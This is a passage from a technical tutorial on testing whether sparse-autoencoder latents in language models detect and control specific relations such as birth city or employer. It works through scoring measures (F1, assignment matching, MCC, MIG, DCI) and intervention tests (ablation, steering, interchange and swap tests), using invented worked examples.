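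Keeping these groups apart helps to diagnose failures. Suppose a latent for "birth city" fires on 98% of the birth-city questions in the selection data, 97% of those about new people and 40% of those with new wordings. It probably responds to "born" or to a particular form of question. If it instead fires on 96% of those with new wordings and 50% of those about new people, it probably depends on something about the first 100 people. Only the group with both new people and new wordings shows how well the latent does when both change.

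That group has 200 questions for each relation, but they combine 100 people with only two wordings. If the latent misses every question in one wording, its score drops by half, and a third wording might have given a very different result. RAVEL has at least 50 wordings for each type of entity. A tester with room for more questions would usually learn more from adding wordings than people.

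## From question to latent: scoring whether a latent detects a relation

In a question-to-latent test, the tester checks whether questions about a relation make its matched latent fire, and only that latent. After choosing the questions, the token and the layer, the tester takes three steps:

1. Run the model on every labelled question and record the activation of every latent at the chosen token. The result is a table with one row per question and one column per latent.
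2. On the selection questions, decide what activation counts as firing and match a latent to each relation.
3. Keep those choices fixed and compute all scores on the test questions.

For the small design above and an SAE with 10,000 latents, the table has 4,800 rows and 10,000 columns. The final scores come from the 1,200 questions with both new people and new wordings. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) also separates fitting from scoring, using half of the samples for each, on data whose true variables are known.

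### Precision, recall and F1

For one latent and one relation, the tester counts hits (the latent fires on a question about the relation), false alarms (it fires on a question about something else) and misses (it stays silent on a question about the relation). Then

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 200 of the 1,200 test questions are about birth city, and a latent fires on 180 of them and on 60 others. Its precision is 180/240 = 0.75, its recall is 180/200 = 0.90, and its F1 score is 0.82. Accuracy would be less informative, because a latent that never fires classifies 1,000 of the 1,200 questions correctly. The baseline for F1 is 0.29, which is the score of a latent that fires on every question, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6.

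Precision also depends on what share of the questions are about the relation. The latent in this example fires on 6% of questions about other relations. If one passage in 10,000 of ordinary text concerned a birth city and the latent fired at the same rates, only about one in 670 of its firings would be correct.

A latent with perfect precision on the test questions may still represent other things. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text would probably contain neither, and a list of questions about other people and places might not either. To find such triggers, the tester has to look at the passages of ordinary text on which the matched latent fires most strongly.

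Low precision counts against "one relation per latent", and low recall points to splitting or absorption. But a perfect F1 score for one latent doesn't establish "one latent per relation", because another latent may also have one.

### Matching latents to relations

The simplest way to match is to give each relation the latent with the highest F1 score. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, call this one-to-one matching, but as they note, nothing stops two concepts from getting the same latent. An assignment algorithm prevents this by choosing all the pairs together, using each latent at most once, so that the total score is as high as possible. Take these invented F1 scores:

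| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| birth city | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| birth country | 0.85 | 0.20 |

If we choose the best latent for each relation, we pick A for both, for an average of 0.88. The assignment algorithm gives A to birth country and B to birth city, for an average of 0.58. Both averages are worth reporting because the large drop between them shows that the two relations share a latent.

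### The confusion matrix and diagonal accuracy

Once every relation has a latent, the tester can see which relations get mixed up. For each question, the tester notes which of the matched latents is most active, then computes for each relation the share of its questions on which each latent comes out on top:

| Questions about | Birth-city latent on top | Birth-country latent on top | Employer latent on top |
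|---|---|---|---|
| birth city | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| birth country | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| employer | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Yang and colleagues' main measure of binding is diagonal accuracy, the average of the diagonal entries. Here it is (0.90 + 0.40 + 1.00)/3 = 0.77, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The whole matrix is more useful than the average because it also shows that the birth-country latent usually loses on its own questions.

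Diagonal accuracy doesn't measure how far the right latent's activation exceeds the others, so Yang and colleagues also define a margin, the average difference between the highest and second-highest activation. Some latent will also rank first when a question concerns a relation that isn't on the list, so a tester should include such questions and check that the matched latents stay inactive. In an ordinary SAE, latents also differ in scale, so one whose activations typically reach 30 will outrank one whose activations reach 3, whatever the question. Dividing each latent's activations by its maximum on the selection questions makes the comparison fairer.

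The number of latents in the comparison matters even more. Yang and colleagues compare only the six reserved latents and leave out the other 10,000. This is easier than picking the right latent from all 10,006, both because a random guess is right one time in six and because the right latent has fewer rivals to beat. Suppose it beats any single rival on 99.9% of questions, independently of the others. It would then beat all five rivals on 99.5% of questions, but all 10,005 on only 0.0045%. Real latents aren't independent and most are inactive on any one question, so the actual drop would be smaller.

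However, ranking all 10,006 latents by activation would be too strict. A latent that fires strongly on the final "Answer:" would rank first on every question, even though it doesn't make the relations harder to tell apart. A better check is to also compute F1 scores for the unmatched latents and report how many come close to the matched latent's score.

### The best of many latents

Searching a large SAE also turns up latents that score well by luck. Suppose a tester has ten questions about birth city and ten about other relations, and each of 10,000 latents fires at random on half of all questions. The chance that a given latent sorts at least 18 of the 20 questions correctly is about 0.02%. Among 10,000 latents, about two will do so on average, and the chance of finding at least one is 87%. Such a latent would have an accuracy of at least 90% on the original questions but only about 50%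 on new ones. Using more questions for the search also reduces the problem. With 200 questions, the best of the 10,000 latents would typically get only about 64% right.

Testing on new questions doesn't rule out latents that distinguish topics by chance. A model's activation vectors differ systematically between, say, sports news and business news, so a latent with random encoder weights will tend to respond a little more to one than to the other. Among tens of thousands of such latents, a few will respond much more to one. The difference will show up again on new text because it is a real property of the model's activations, even though the latents' weights did not come from SAE training.

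In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which one part kept its random starting values. For each of several concepts, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story, they picked the latent whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then trained a classifier on that latent alone. At one sparsity setting, the accuracy was 0.70 for a fully trained SAE and 0.65 for one with a random encoder, where guessing gives 0.50. The SAE with a random encoder therefore had three quarters of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing. A version with random decoder directions and a trained encoder also reached 0.70, but that is less surprising, since the decoder doesn't determine when a latent fires.

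An SAE can also reconstruct its input well and still miss most of the underlying directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Three of the four SAE types they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. If language models are similar, a rarely mentioned relation may have no latent of its own even in an SAE that reconstructs well.

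A tester should therefore repeat the whole search on an SAE with a random encoder and the same number of latents. If the best random latent for "birth city" has an F1 score of 0.75, a trained latent's score of 0.82 is weak evidence that the trained SAE learned to detect the relation.

### Spread over latents and over relations

Yang and colleagues use two measures of how many latents share a relation. For one relation, take each latent's average activation on the relation's questions and divide it by the total over all latents. This gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The top-1 share is the largest of them, and the effective number of latents is

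N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum inside the brackets is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80, and N = e^0.80 ≈ 2.2. Three equal shares give N = 3, and a single latent gives N = 1. The effective number can change while the top-1 share stays the same. If one latent has a share of 0.7 and 30 others have 0.01 each, the top-1 share is still 0.7, but the effective number rises to 5.1.

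Both depend on which latents the total includes. Yang and colleagues' formula sums over the six reserved latents, so N can't exceed 6. But they report values in the hundreds and thousands for an ordinary SAE, which requires a sum over many more latents. Latents that fire on every question also raise N for every relation. A tester can reduce this effect by first subtracting each latent's average activation on the other relations and setting negative results to zero.

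Top-1 share and effective number test whether each relation has a single latent, but not whether that latent serves only one relation. If the same single latent serves birth city and birth country, both measures equal 1 for each relation.

*DCI-ES* (2022), a framework for evaluating representations whose true factors are known, has a measure for each direction. The tester trains a classifier to predict the relation from the latents and records how important each latent is for each relation. Disentanglement measures how concentrated one latent's importance is on a single relation, and completeness measures how concentrated one relation's importance is on a single latent. With K relations and L latents, the formulas that Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, use amount to

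disentanglement of latent i = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ

completeness of relation j = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log_L qᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is relation j's share of latent i's importance, and qᵢⱼ is latent i's share of the importance for relation j. Low disentanglement means that a latent serves several relations. Low completeness means that a relation is spread over several latents, which is what Mueller and colleagues mostly found in ordinary SAEs.

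Disentanglement is a strict measure, so a latent with 75% of its importance on one of six relations and 5% on each of the others scores only 0.46. Completeness is more lenient for large SAEs because it equals 1 − ln N / ln L, where N is the effective number of latents computed from the same importance shares. A relation spread evenly over ten latents has a completeness of 0.50 in an SAE with 100 latents and 0.75 in one with 10,000. N is therefore better for comparing SAEs of different sizes.

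The classifier can also miss duplicate latents. If two latents always fire together, a classifier that already uses one gains nothing from the other and may give it no importance. The relation then looks complete, as if only one latent detected it, when two do.

### Correlation

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses correlations instead of firing counts. For each latent and relation, the tester computes the correlation between the latent's activation and a label that is 1 for the relation's questions and 0 for all others. An assignment algorithm then pairs each relation with a different latent to maximize the total correlation, and the MCC is the average correlation over the pairs. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) and *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) both describe this version. Mueller and colleagues instead take the highest correlation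 for each concept, so the same latent can be matched to more than one concept.

Rescaling a latent doesn't change its correlations, so differences in typical strength between latents don't affect the score. Variation in a single latent's strength can still lower it. A latent that fires only on birth-city questions, and on all of them, with strength 1 on half and 5 on the other half, has a perfect F1 score but a correlation of 0.81. The usual definition also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a latent that is inactive only on birth-city questions would count as a perfect match. A test of whether a latent fires for a relation should keep the sign.

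The MCC also depends on how often the true factors occur together. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) derives a formula for the MCC of a representation that recovers one factor exactly and mixes two others. If half of each of those two leaks into the other, the MCC is 0.93 when the two factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.8. This matters more for labels taken from ordinary text, where a person's employer and work city often appear in the same sentence, than for test questions that each cover a single relation.

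### The mutual information gap

Mutual information measures how much the activation of a latent reduces uncertainty about a label, in bits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, used it to define the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor k, find the two latents with the most information about it, and compute

gap = (I₁ − I₂) / H

where I₁ and I₂ are the information in the best and second-best latent, and H is the entropy of the factor, meaning the total uncertainty about it. The MIG is the average gap over all factors. It falls when a second latent is also informative, so it is mainly a test of "one latent per relation".

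Chen and colleagues used generated images that varied in factors such as an object's size (six values) and rotation (40 values), and they wanted a single latent to represent all of a factor's values. Relations can fit this scheme in two ways, with very different results. Suppose six relations are equally common and each has a perfect latent, one that is active only on questions about that relation.

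If each relation is a separate yes/no label, the label "birth city" has an entropy of 0.650 bits, and the birth-city latent removes all of it. The employer latent removes 0.048 bits, because the question can't be about a birth city when that latent fires. The gap is (0.650 − 0.048)/0.650 = 0.93, and the average gap across relations is the same by symmetry.

If the relation is instead a single label with six values, its entropy is 2.585 bits, and each of the six latents gives 0.650 bits of information about it. The best and second-best latents tie, so the gap is 0. The gap would be 1 only if one latent fired with a different strength for each of the six values and no other latent carried any information about the relation, which is close to the opposite of a one-to-one match.

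Even with yes/no labels, the ceiling depends on the number of relations. It is 0 for two relations (each latent is then the exact reverse of the other), 0.73 for three, 0.93 for six and 0.99 for 20. It is therefore hard to judge an average such as the 0.173 that Yang and colleagues report for six reserved latents without knowing the ceiling under their exact definition.

A tester can find the ceiling for a score by scoring the true labels against themselves, as if they were latents. Srivastava, Gutfreund and colleagues (2019) did this in *SimVAE* for a program that draws rectangles inside a fixed frame. Wide rectangles have less room to move sideways, so width and position are correlated, and the true values scored 0.82. Their model's score of 0.56 looks better when compared with this ceiling than with 1.

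The score also depends on how the tester estimates mutual information. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) sorts each latent's values into 20 bins, using 10,000 examples. If the bins are equally wide and an SAE latent's highest activation is 50, an activation of 2 falls into the same bin as 0, so the score treats weak firing as no firing. Recording only whether the latent fires avoids this problem but discards how strongly it fires.

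The MIG can also be high for a latent shared between relations if the latent fires at a different strength for each. A latent that fires with strength 1 for birth city and strength 2 for birth country identifies both relations perfectly, and the gap for each can still be 0.93. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020) proposes a companion score, MIG-sup, which measures the gap between one latent's information about its best and second-best factors, each divided by that factor's entropy. The latent with two strengths has a MIG-sup of 0.

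MIG-sup averages over "meaningful" latents. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) points out that there is no objective threshold for what counts as meaningful, although the choice of threshold can change the score a lot. In an SAE with 10,000 latents, most have nothing to do with the relations on the list. Averaging over only the matched latents avoids the need for a threshold, and it fits the one-to-one claim, which is about those latents.

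### The measures compared

The following table applies the measures to three invented SAEs, each with 12 latents that are either on or off, and six equally common relations. In "perfect", six latents fire for one relation each. In "shared", one latent fires for both birth city and birth country, and four latents fire for one other relation each. In "duplicated", every relation has two identical latents. The remaining latents never fire. (For disentanglement and completeness, a latent's importance is its share of the activation, and the average for disentanglement covers only latents that fire.)

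| Measure | Perfect | Shared | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 of each relation's best latent | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Diagonal accuracy, a different latent for each relation | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| MCC with assignment | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Disentanglement | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Top-1 share | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of latents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| MIG with yes/no labels | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0 |

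F1, diagonal accuracy, MCC and disentanglement get worse when relations share a latent, so they test whether each latent detects only one relation. They stay at 1 when every latent has a duplicate, so perfect scores on all four don't establish a one-to-one match. Top-1 share, effective number and completeness get worse when latents are duplicated but not when relations share a latent, so a tester needs at least one measure from each group. The MIG drops in both cases here, but a low value doesn't show which one occurred.

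### A full test on images

Klotz and colleagues combined matching, a random baseline and a test with altered inputs in one study. They studied image models, so their results provide no direct evidence about relations, but the method carries over. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on activation vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. The concepts were labels people had given to photographs, covering 312 bird attributes (such as a striped breast) in one data set and 80 kinds of object in the other. They counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

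Besides matching each concept to the single latent with the highest F1 score, they matched it to small groups of latents with a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Start with all the images that have the concept.
2. Choose the latent whose firing best fits the images not yet covered.
3. Count the images on which it fires as covered.
4. Repeat, treating the group as firing whenever any member fires. Stop when another latent no longer raises the group's F1 score, or when the group reaches a size limit (three in the main experiments).

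In the first section's invented table, one latent fired on 55 of 100 employer questions and another fired on the remaining 45. The first latent alone has an F1 score of 0.71, and the pair scores 1. For step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight. A later latent can add cases that an earlier one missed, but it can't remove the earlier one's false alarms.

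A group of latents is more likely to match by chance than a single latent, and chance matches are also more likely in a large SAE than in a small one. To correct for this, they ran the same matching on an untrained SAE of the same size and subtracted its score. The untrained score rose steadily with the number of latents for both models and both data sets, so raw scores would have favoured large SAEs. After the correction, groups still generally matched better than single latents, as one would expect if SAEs split concepts. When they allowed groups of up to 20 latents in one SAE, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer.

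A group's score depended heavily on how its latents were chosen. In one SAE with 2,048 latents, the ten latents with the highest individual F1 scores had a corrected group score of 0.16, while a group of up to ten latents chosen by matching pursuit scored 0.40.

Trained SAEs clearly outscored untrained ones in Klotz and colleagues' tests, whereas Korznikov and colleagues found only small gaps. Klotz and colleagues used much smaller SAEs, which have fewer latents that could score well by chance. They also used a weaker baseline than Korznikov and colleagues, who trained the firing thresholds and decoder of their random-encoder SAEs. A tester working with a large SAE should use the stronger baseline.

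A latent can match a label because it represents something that usually appears with the labeled concept. The latent matched to "sports ball" in one SAE fired most strongly on four tennis pictures, one of which showed no ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures differing in one concept. In 2,933 pairs, a bird's attribute changes, such as from a solid breast to a spotted one, and in another 2,534, one kind of object is removed from a scene.

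The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures the response. For the added attribute, it takes the share of pairs in which the matched group switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. It then subtracts the same difference for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, and the "solid" group switches on in 10% and off in 50%, the score is 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95, out of a possible 2. When an edit only removes an object, the maximum is 1. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

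Larger SAEs often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird pictures, the corrected matching score rose as SAE size increased to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On CLIP's object pictures, matching improved for all four SAE types and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that size, TAPAScore fell for three of the four types. One possible reason is that a larger SAE contains more latents for things that merely accompany a concept, such as tennis, and the matching procedure picks some of them.

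The pattern has exceptions. With DINOv2 the decline was generally milder, and the Matryoshka SAE had its highest TAPAScore on birds at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. More generally, a matching score doesn't reliably predict the response to edits. Across the SAEs they trained on CLIP, the two scores rose together on birds, but on objects the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single latents.

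They also checked whether groups matched to unedited attributes changed. This happened in 12% of cases for objects and 21% for birds, which they regard as low. But 21% is high for a one-to-one claim, although some of these changes may come from faulty edits. They rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter and rejected about 11%.

Faulty edits are much less of a problem with relations, because matched pairs of questions can serve as the edits. When "birth city" is changed to "work city" in a question about the same person, the birth-city latent should switch off, the work-city latent should switch on, and the latents for university, employer and the two years should stay the same.

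## From latent to answer: removing, adding and swapping latents

A latent that fires on every birth-city question and on no others may still play no part in the answer. Later layers might not use what it adds to the activation vector, and might instead use something else present on the same questions. A latent-to-answer test checks for this by changing the latent. The tester runs the model up to the chosen layer, changes the activation vector at the chosen token, runs the remaining layers as usual, and compares the new answer with the normal one.

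### Removing a latent

Removal (also called ablation) tests whether the model needs a latent. For latent i it takes three steps:

1. Compute the latents, the reconstruction x̂ and the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
2. Set zᵢ to zero and decode again, which gives x̂ − zᵢdᵢ.
3. Add the error back and pass the result to the next layer:

x′ = x̂ − zᵢdᵢ + e = x − zᵢdᵢ

This procedure is equivalent to subtracting the latent's contribution from the original vector. Suppose x = (3.0, 4.0), its reconstruction is (2.6, 3.5), and latent i fires with strength 2 in the direction (1, 0), so it contributes (2, 0). Decoding without the latent gives (0.6, 3.5), and adding the error of (0.4, 0.5) gives (1.0, 4.0), which is x minus (2, 0). The second entry is still 4.0 because the latent contributes only to the first.

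Without the third step, the test would change two things at once, by removing the latent and by introducing the SAE's reconstruction error. A tester could then blame the latent for damage that the reconstruction caused, so Mueller and colleagues add the error back. But the error can contain information about the relation that the SAE failed to capture, and the model may use it to answer correctly even after the removal.

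The basic score is the drop in accuracy after removal. Suppose removing the birth-city latent cuts accuracy from 100% to 35% on birth-city questions and from 100% to 97% on employer questions. The drops are 65 and 3 points. Both are needed because removing a latent that the model relies on for every question would also cause a large drop on birth-city questions.

Removing a comparison latent as well shows how much damage any change of that size does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for latents whose decoder directions point to a coherent group of output tokens. They paired each one with a latent of matched size that fired at the same position but had no such group. For each removal, they measured the change in the logit (the model's raw score) of the token most associated with the first latent. Across 16 sets of 100 latents from Gemma-2-9B and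 Llama-3.1-8B, removing the first latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for these latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

A small drop is harder to interpret than a large one. A duplicate latent may supply the same information, or later layers may extract the relation again from the question's other tokens. Absorption may also have kept the latent from firing on that question, in which case removing it changes nothing.

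Removal's sensitivity to duplicates also makes it useful for testing a one-to-one claim. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, that strengthening a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when many others share the concept. Setting latents to zero eliminates a concept's influence only if the tester has found every latent that represents it. A large drop after removing one latent is therefore evidence for "one latent per relation" that adding a latent can't provide.

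### Adding a latent

Adding a latent, usually called steering, tests whether it is enough to change the answer. The tester takes a question about one relation and adds the decoder direction of another relation's latent j:

x′ = x + αdⱼ

The strength α is a number the tester chooses. No reconstruction is involved, so there is no error to add back.

Strength values are hard to compare across papers because researchers measure them in different units. Yang and colleagues use the formula as it stands. Mueller and colleagues set the latent to α times its highest activation in the training data. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) adds α times the activation of whichever latent is most active on the prompt. Suppose latent j is inactive on the question, its highest activation in training was 30, and the most active latent on this prompt has an activation of 50. A strength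 of 2 then raises latent j to 2, 60 and 100 under the three methods, respectively. Decoder directions can also differ in length, which makes comparison harder still.

Strength is more meaningful when measured in units of the latent's average activation on questions about its own relation. At a strength of 1, the latent is as active as it usually is on those questions. If the answer changes only at a strength of 10, the latent's direction can influence the model, but this is weak evidence that the latent does so in normal use.

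Adding any long enough vector disrupts a model, so the tester should repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. The tester must also decide whether to intervene only at the last token of the question or at every token of the answer as well. An answer such as a full date or the name of a university takes several tokens, and intervening at each of them gives the latent more chances to affect the wording.

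### Copying a latent from another prompt

An interchange intervention avoids the choice of strength by taking the latent's value from another prompt. Huang and colleagues argue for this because most values a tester could choose would never occur in the model on any real input. The tester runs a source prompt and records the latent's activation, then sets the latent to that value while the model works on a base prompt:

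x′ = x_base + (zᵢ,source − zᵢ,base)dᵢ

For relations, the base could be "When was Marie Curie born?" and the source "Which university did Albert Einstein attend?" Suppose the birth-date latent has an activation of 8 on the base and 0 on the source, and the university latent has an activation of 0 on the base and 6 on the source. Copying both activations from the source to the base subtracts 8 times the birth-date direction and adds 6 times the university direction. If the model now answers "University of Paris", where Curie studied, the copied latents encoded the relation. If it answers "ETH Zurich", Einstein's university, they encoded the value or the whole fact.

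Huang and colleagues score such interventions in their RAVEL data set. Suppose a latent, or group of latents, is supposed to represent a city's continent. The tester copies it from "Tokyo is a large city" into prompts about Paris. "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia", but "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French". There are three scores:

- Cause is the share of trials on the target attribute in which the model gives the source entity's value (Asia).
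- Isolation is the share of trials on another attribute in which the model keeps the base entity's value (French), averaged over all the other attributes.
- The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Isolation.

If Cause is 0.70 for continent, and the model keeps the right country in 60% of trials and the right language in 90%, then Isolation is 0.75 and the Disentangle score, the average of Cause and Isolation, is 0.725. An intervention that does nothing still scores about 0.5, because its Cause is near 0 and its Isolation is near 1. The SAE that Huang and colleagues trained did no better than that on new entities. Cause and Isolation should therefore always be reported separately.

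Huang and colleagues also found that copying more latents generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Isolation score. A good score for a group of 50 latents therefore doesn't support a claim about one latent, which needs a test that copies only that latent.

The reconstruction error causes more trouble when swapping latents than when removing them. Karvonen and colleagues normally add it back, but in their version of RAVEL this often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02, so they left it out. The score may drop because the error from the Paris prompt still contains information about Paris, which counteracts the values copied from Tokyo. A tester who leaves the error out should compare the results with a run on the unedited reconstruction, so that damage from the reconstruction isn't counted as an effect of the latents.

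RAVEL's scores suit latents that encode attribute values. Intervening on a relation latent should instead change which attribute the model retrieves, while leaving the subject unchanged.

### The swap test

The swap test of Yang and colleagues includes this requirement. They ask about one relation, activate the latent of another, and count a success only if the model gives the second relation's correct answer for the same person:

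swap success = (number of trials with the target relation's correct answer for that subject) / (number of trials)

Their paper describes two ways to activate the latent. In the first, they add αdⱼ to the activation vector and leave everything else in place. In the second, they set the original relation's latent to zero and the target's to α, then replace the activation vector with the SAE's output. The first way is harder on the latent because the original relation is still present and competes with the new one. The second removes that competition but also drops the reconstruction error. A version that removes the original latent i and keeps the error is

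x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

Results from these versions aren't interchangeable, so a tester should name the one used.

Here is an invented trial. The question is "When was Marie Curie born?", and the tester activates the latent matched to "university". Four kinds of answer are possible:

| Model's answer | Successful swap? | Right type of answer? |
|---|---|---|
| University of Paris | yes | yes |
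| Heidelberg University | no | yes |
| 7 November 1867 | no | no |
| "of of of of" | no | no |

The first answer means the model retrieved Curie's university, although the question asked for her birth date. One such result could be due to chance, but a high success rate across many people with different universities would be hard to explain unless the latent signals the relation.

The third answer means the change had no visible effect. The strength may be too low, the original relation may have outweighed the change, or later layers may not use this latent. The fourth usually means the strength is too high, and it provides no evidence about the relation.

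The second answer is the most informative failure because it shows that the latent can switch the type of answer from a date to a university. But a latent for "the answer is a university" would do that too. Such a latent raises the scores of university names by the same amounts for every person, whereas finding the right university requires the model's stored information about Curie. The second answer doesn't rule out a relation latent, however. The latent may have started the right retrieval while the added vector masked the information about Curie, particularly at high strength.

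Several checks can separate these explanations:

- Compare the wrong answers across people. If nearly everyone gets "Heidelberg University", the latent probably promotes particular names or a type of answer.
- Score each answer against another person's university. If half the people attended the same one, a latent that always produces its name will succeed in half the trials, and this shuffled score will reveal it.
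- Swap between relations with the same answer type. Activating "work city" on a birth-city question should change one city into another, which a latent for "the answer is a city" can't do reliably. (The tester has to leave out people who work where they were born.)

Yang and colleagues report that the answer was still of the right type in 75% of the 154 failed swaps at a strength of 2 and 83% of the 766 at a strength of 10, with 1,000 trials at each strength. They take the increase as a sign that stronger interventions switch the type more reliably. But failures were five times as common at the higher strength, and across all trials, including successes, the share of right-type answers fell from 96% to 87%. Their measure also doesn't show whether the answer changed, so a failed swap from birth city to work city would count as the right type even if the answer stayed the same.

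### Choosing the strength

As strength increases, a typical latent first has no effect, then changes the answer, and finally makes the text incoherent. When Arad and colleagues used a latent that promotes the word "hair", the model continued "She saw a" with a woman in dark clothes at low strength, a girl whose hair was a mess at medium strength, and "hair" over and over at high strength. In Yang and colleagues' swap test, the success rate rose from 54% at a strength of 1 to 85% at 2, then fell to 23% at 10. Testing at only one strength could therefore miss a latent that works at another.

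A sweep tries a range of strengths, usually spaced by a roughly constant factor because the useful range isn't known in advance. Yang and colleagues used twelve strengths, from 0.1 to 1,000. At each strength, the tester should record how often the swap succeeds, the shares of the other three outcomes, and how often a random direction of the same length succeeds.

The tester then has to choose the best strength on one set of questions and report its score on another. Otherwise, luck inflates the score. If all twelve strengths have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 100 independent trials, the highest observed rate will average about 58%. With 1,000 trials each, it will average about 53%. Yang and colleagues chose the best strength on the same held-out questions they used to report its score. With 1,000 trials and a clear peak, this probably inflated their figure only slightly, but the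 effect is larger in small tests, or when the tester also picks the best layer or a separate strength for each relation.

Choosing the best strength for each question is much worse. If a latent succeeds by chance in 10% of trials at each strength, and the tester counts a question as a success when any of twelve strengths works, the success rate will be 72%.

In the small design described earlier, the 480 questions used to choose the layer and firing threshold can also be used to choose the strength. Each question can be swapped to any of the five other relations, which gives 2,400 trials. The 1,200 questions with new people and new wordings give 6,000 trials for the final score, all at the strength already chosen. Many of these trials share a person, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 6,000 independent trials.

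When comparing two SAEs, the tester should choose a strength for each separately, because using the same number for both would favour the SAE whose decoder directions have a suitable length.

### Measuring side effects

A swap test records whether the target relation's answer appears, but not what else the latent changes. Mueller and colleagues measure this with a table of effects. They activate the latent matched to each concept i in turn and record the change Sᵢⱼ in the log-odds of every concept j (the logarithm of the odds that the concept is present). From this table they compute two ratios:

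selectivity of latent i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of concept i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Both sums leave out i and other values of the same concept. For the news domain, for example, they leave out science and fantasy. Selectivity compares the effect of concept i's latent on i with its effects on the other concepts. Independence compares that same effect with the effects of the other concepts' latents on i.

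Take these invented effects for three relations:

| Latent activated | Effect on birth city | Effect on employer | Effect on university | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birth city | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4/2 = 2.0 |
| employer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| university | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| **Independence** | 4/8 = 0.5 | 3/1 = 3.0 | 2/2 = 1.0 | |

The birth-city latent is fairly selective, but the birth-city relation isn't independent, because the university latent affects it even more than the birth-city latent does. Low selectivity is evidence against "one relation per latent", and low independence is evidence against "one latent per relation". However, the table covers only the matched latents, so it would miss a duplicate latent that isn't matched to any relation.

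Neither ratio has an upper limit, because the denominator leaves out the latent's effect on its own concept. Mueller and colleagues report averages between 0.23 and 0.84 for different SAEs, and a maximum of 1.67 for a single concept. A value of 1 is far from perfect, because it means that the intended effect is only as large as the side effects combined.

The ratios also fall as the list of relations grows. If a latent has an effect of 4 on its own relation and 0.5 on every other, its selectivity is 1.6 with six relations and 0.42 with 20. Dividing by the average side effect instead of the sum would give 8 in both cases. The formulas use absolute values, so a latent that makes its own relation less likely can also score well. The tester should therefore check the sign of Sᵢᵢ.

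A latent's side effects might depend on which other latents are active. Mueller and colleagues tested this by activating two latents together and comparing the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect matched the sum almost exactly, even for latents with large side effects. So finding that two latents don't interact is not evidence that either one affects only its own concept.

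### Effects on a probe and effects on the answer

Mueller and colleagues took the log-odds in their table from a linear probe on the model's final layer, not from the text the model produced. A probe gives a graded score for every concept at once, but a change in its output is weaker evidence than a change in the model's answer.

The reason is clearest for a probe at the same layer as the SAE. If the probe computes w · x for some vector w, then adding αdⱼ changes its output by

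w · (x + αdⱼ) − w · x = α(w · dⱼ)

This depends only on the strength and on the angle and lengths of two vectors. It would be the same if the rest of the model didn't use the direction. Targeted probe perturbation, one of the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, has this limitation. They set the latents most relevant to one class to zero and measure how much the accuracy of each class's probe falls. The test takes little compute because it needs only the SAE and stored activation vectors, but it can't show whether the model uses those latents.

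Mueller and colleagues note that a probe at the final layer is better because the change has to persist through the layers in between. But the model may still not use the information the probe detects. After the intervention, a final-layer probe might classify a question as being about a university while the model answers "7 November 1867".

The generated answer is the most direct evidence, but it may not show partial effects. If removing a latent lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.55, the model will still give that answer, and accuracy won't change. Recording the probabilities of the original and target answers is therefore also useful, because they are as sensitive as a probe and come from the model itself.

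### Latents that detect and latents that control

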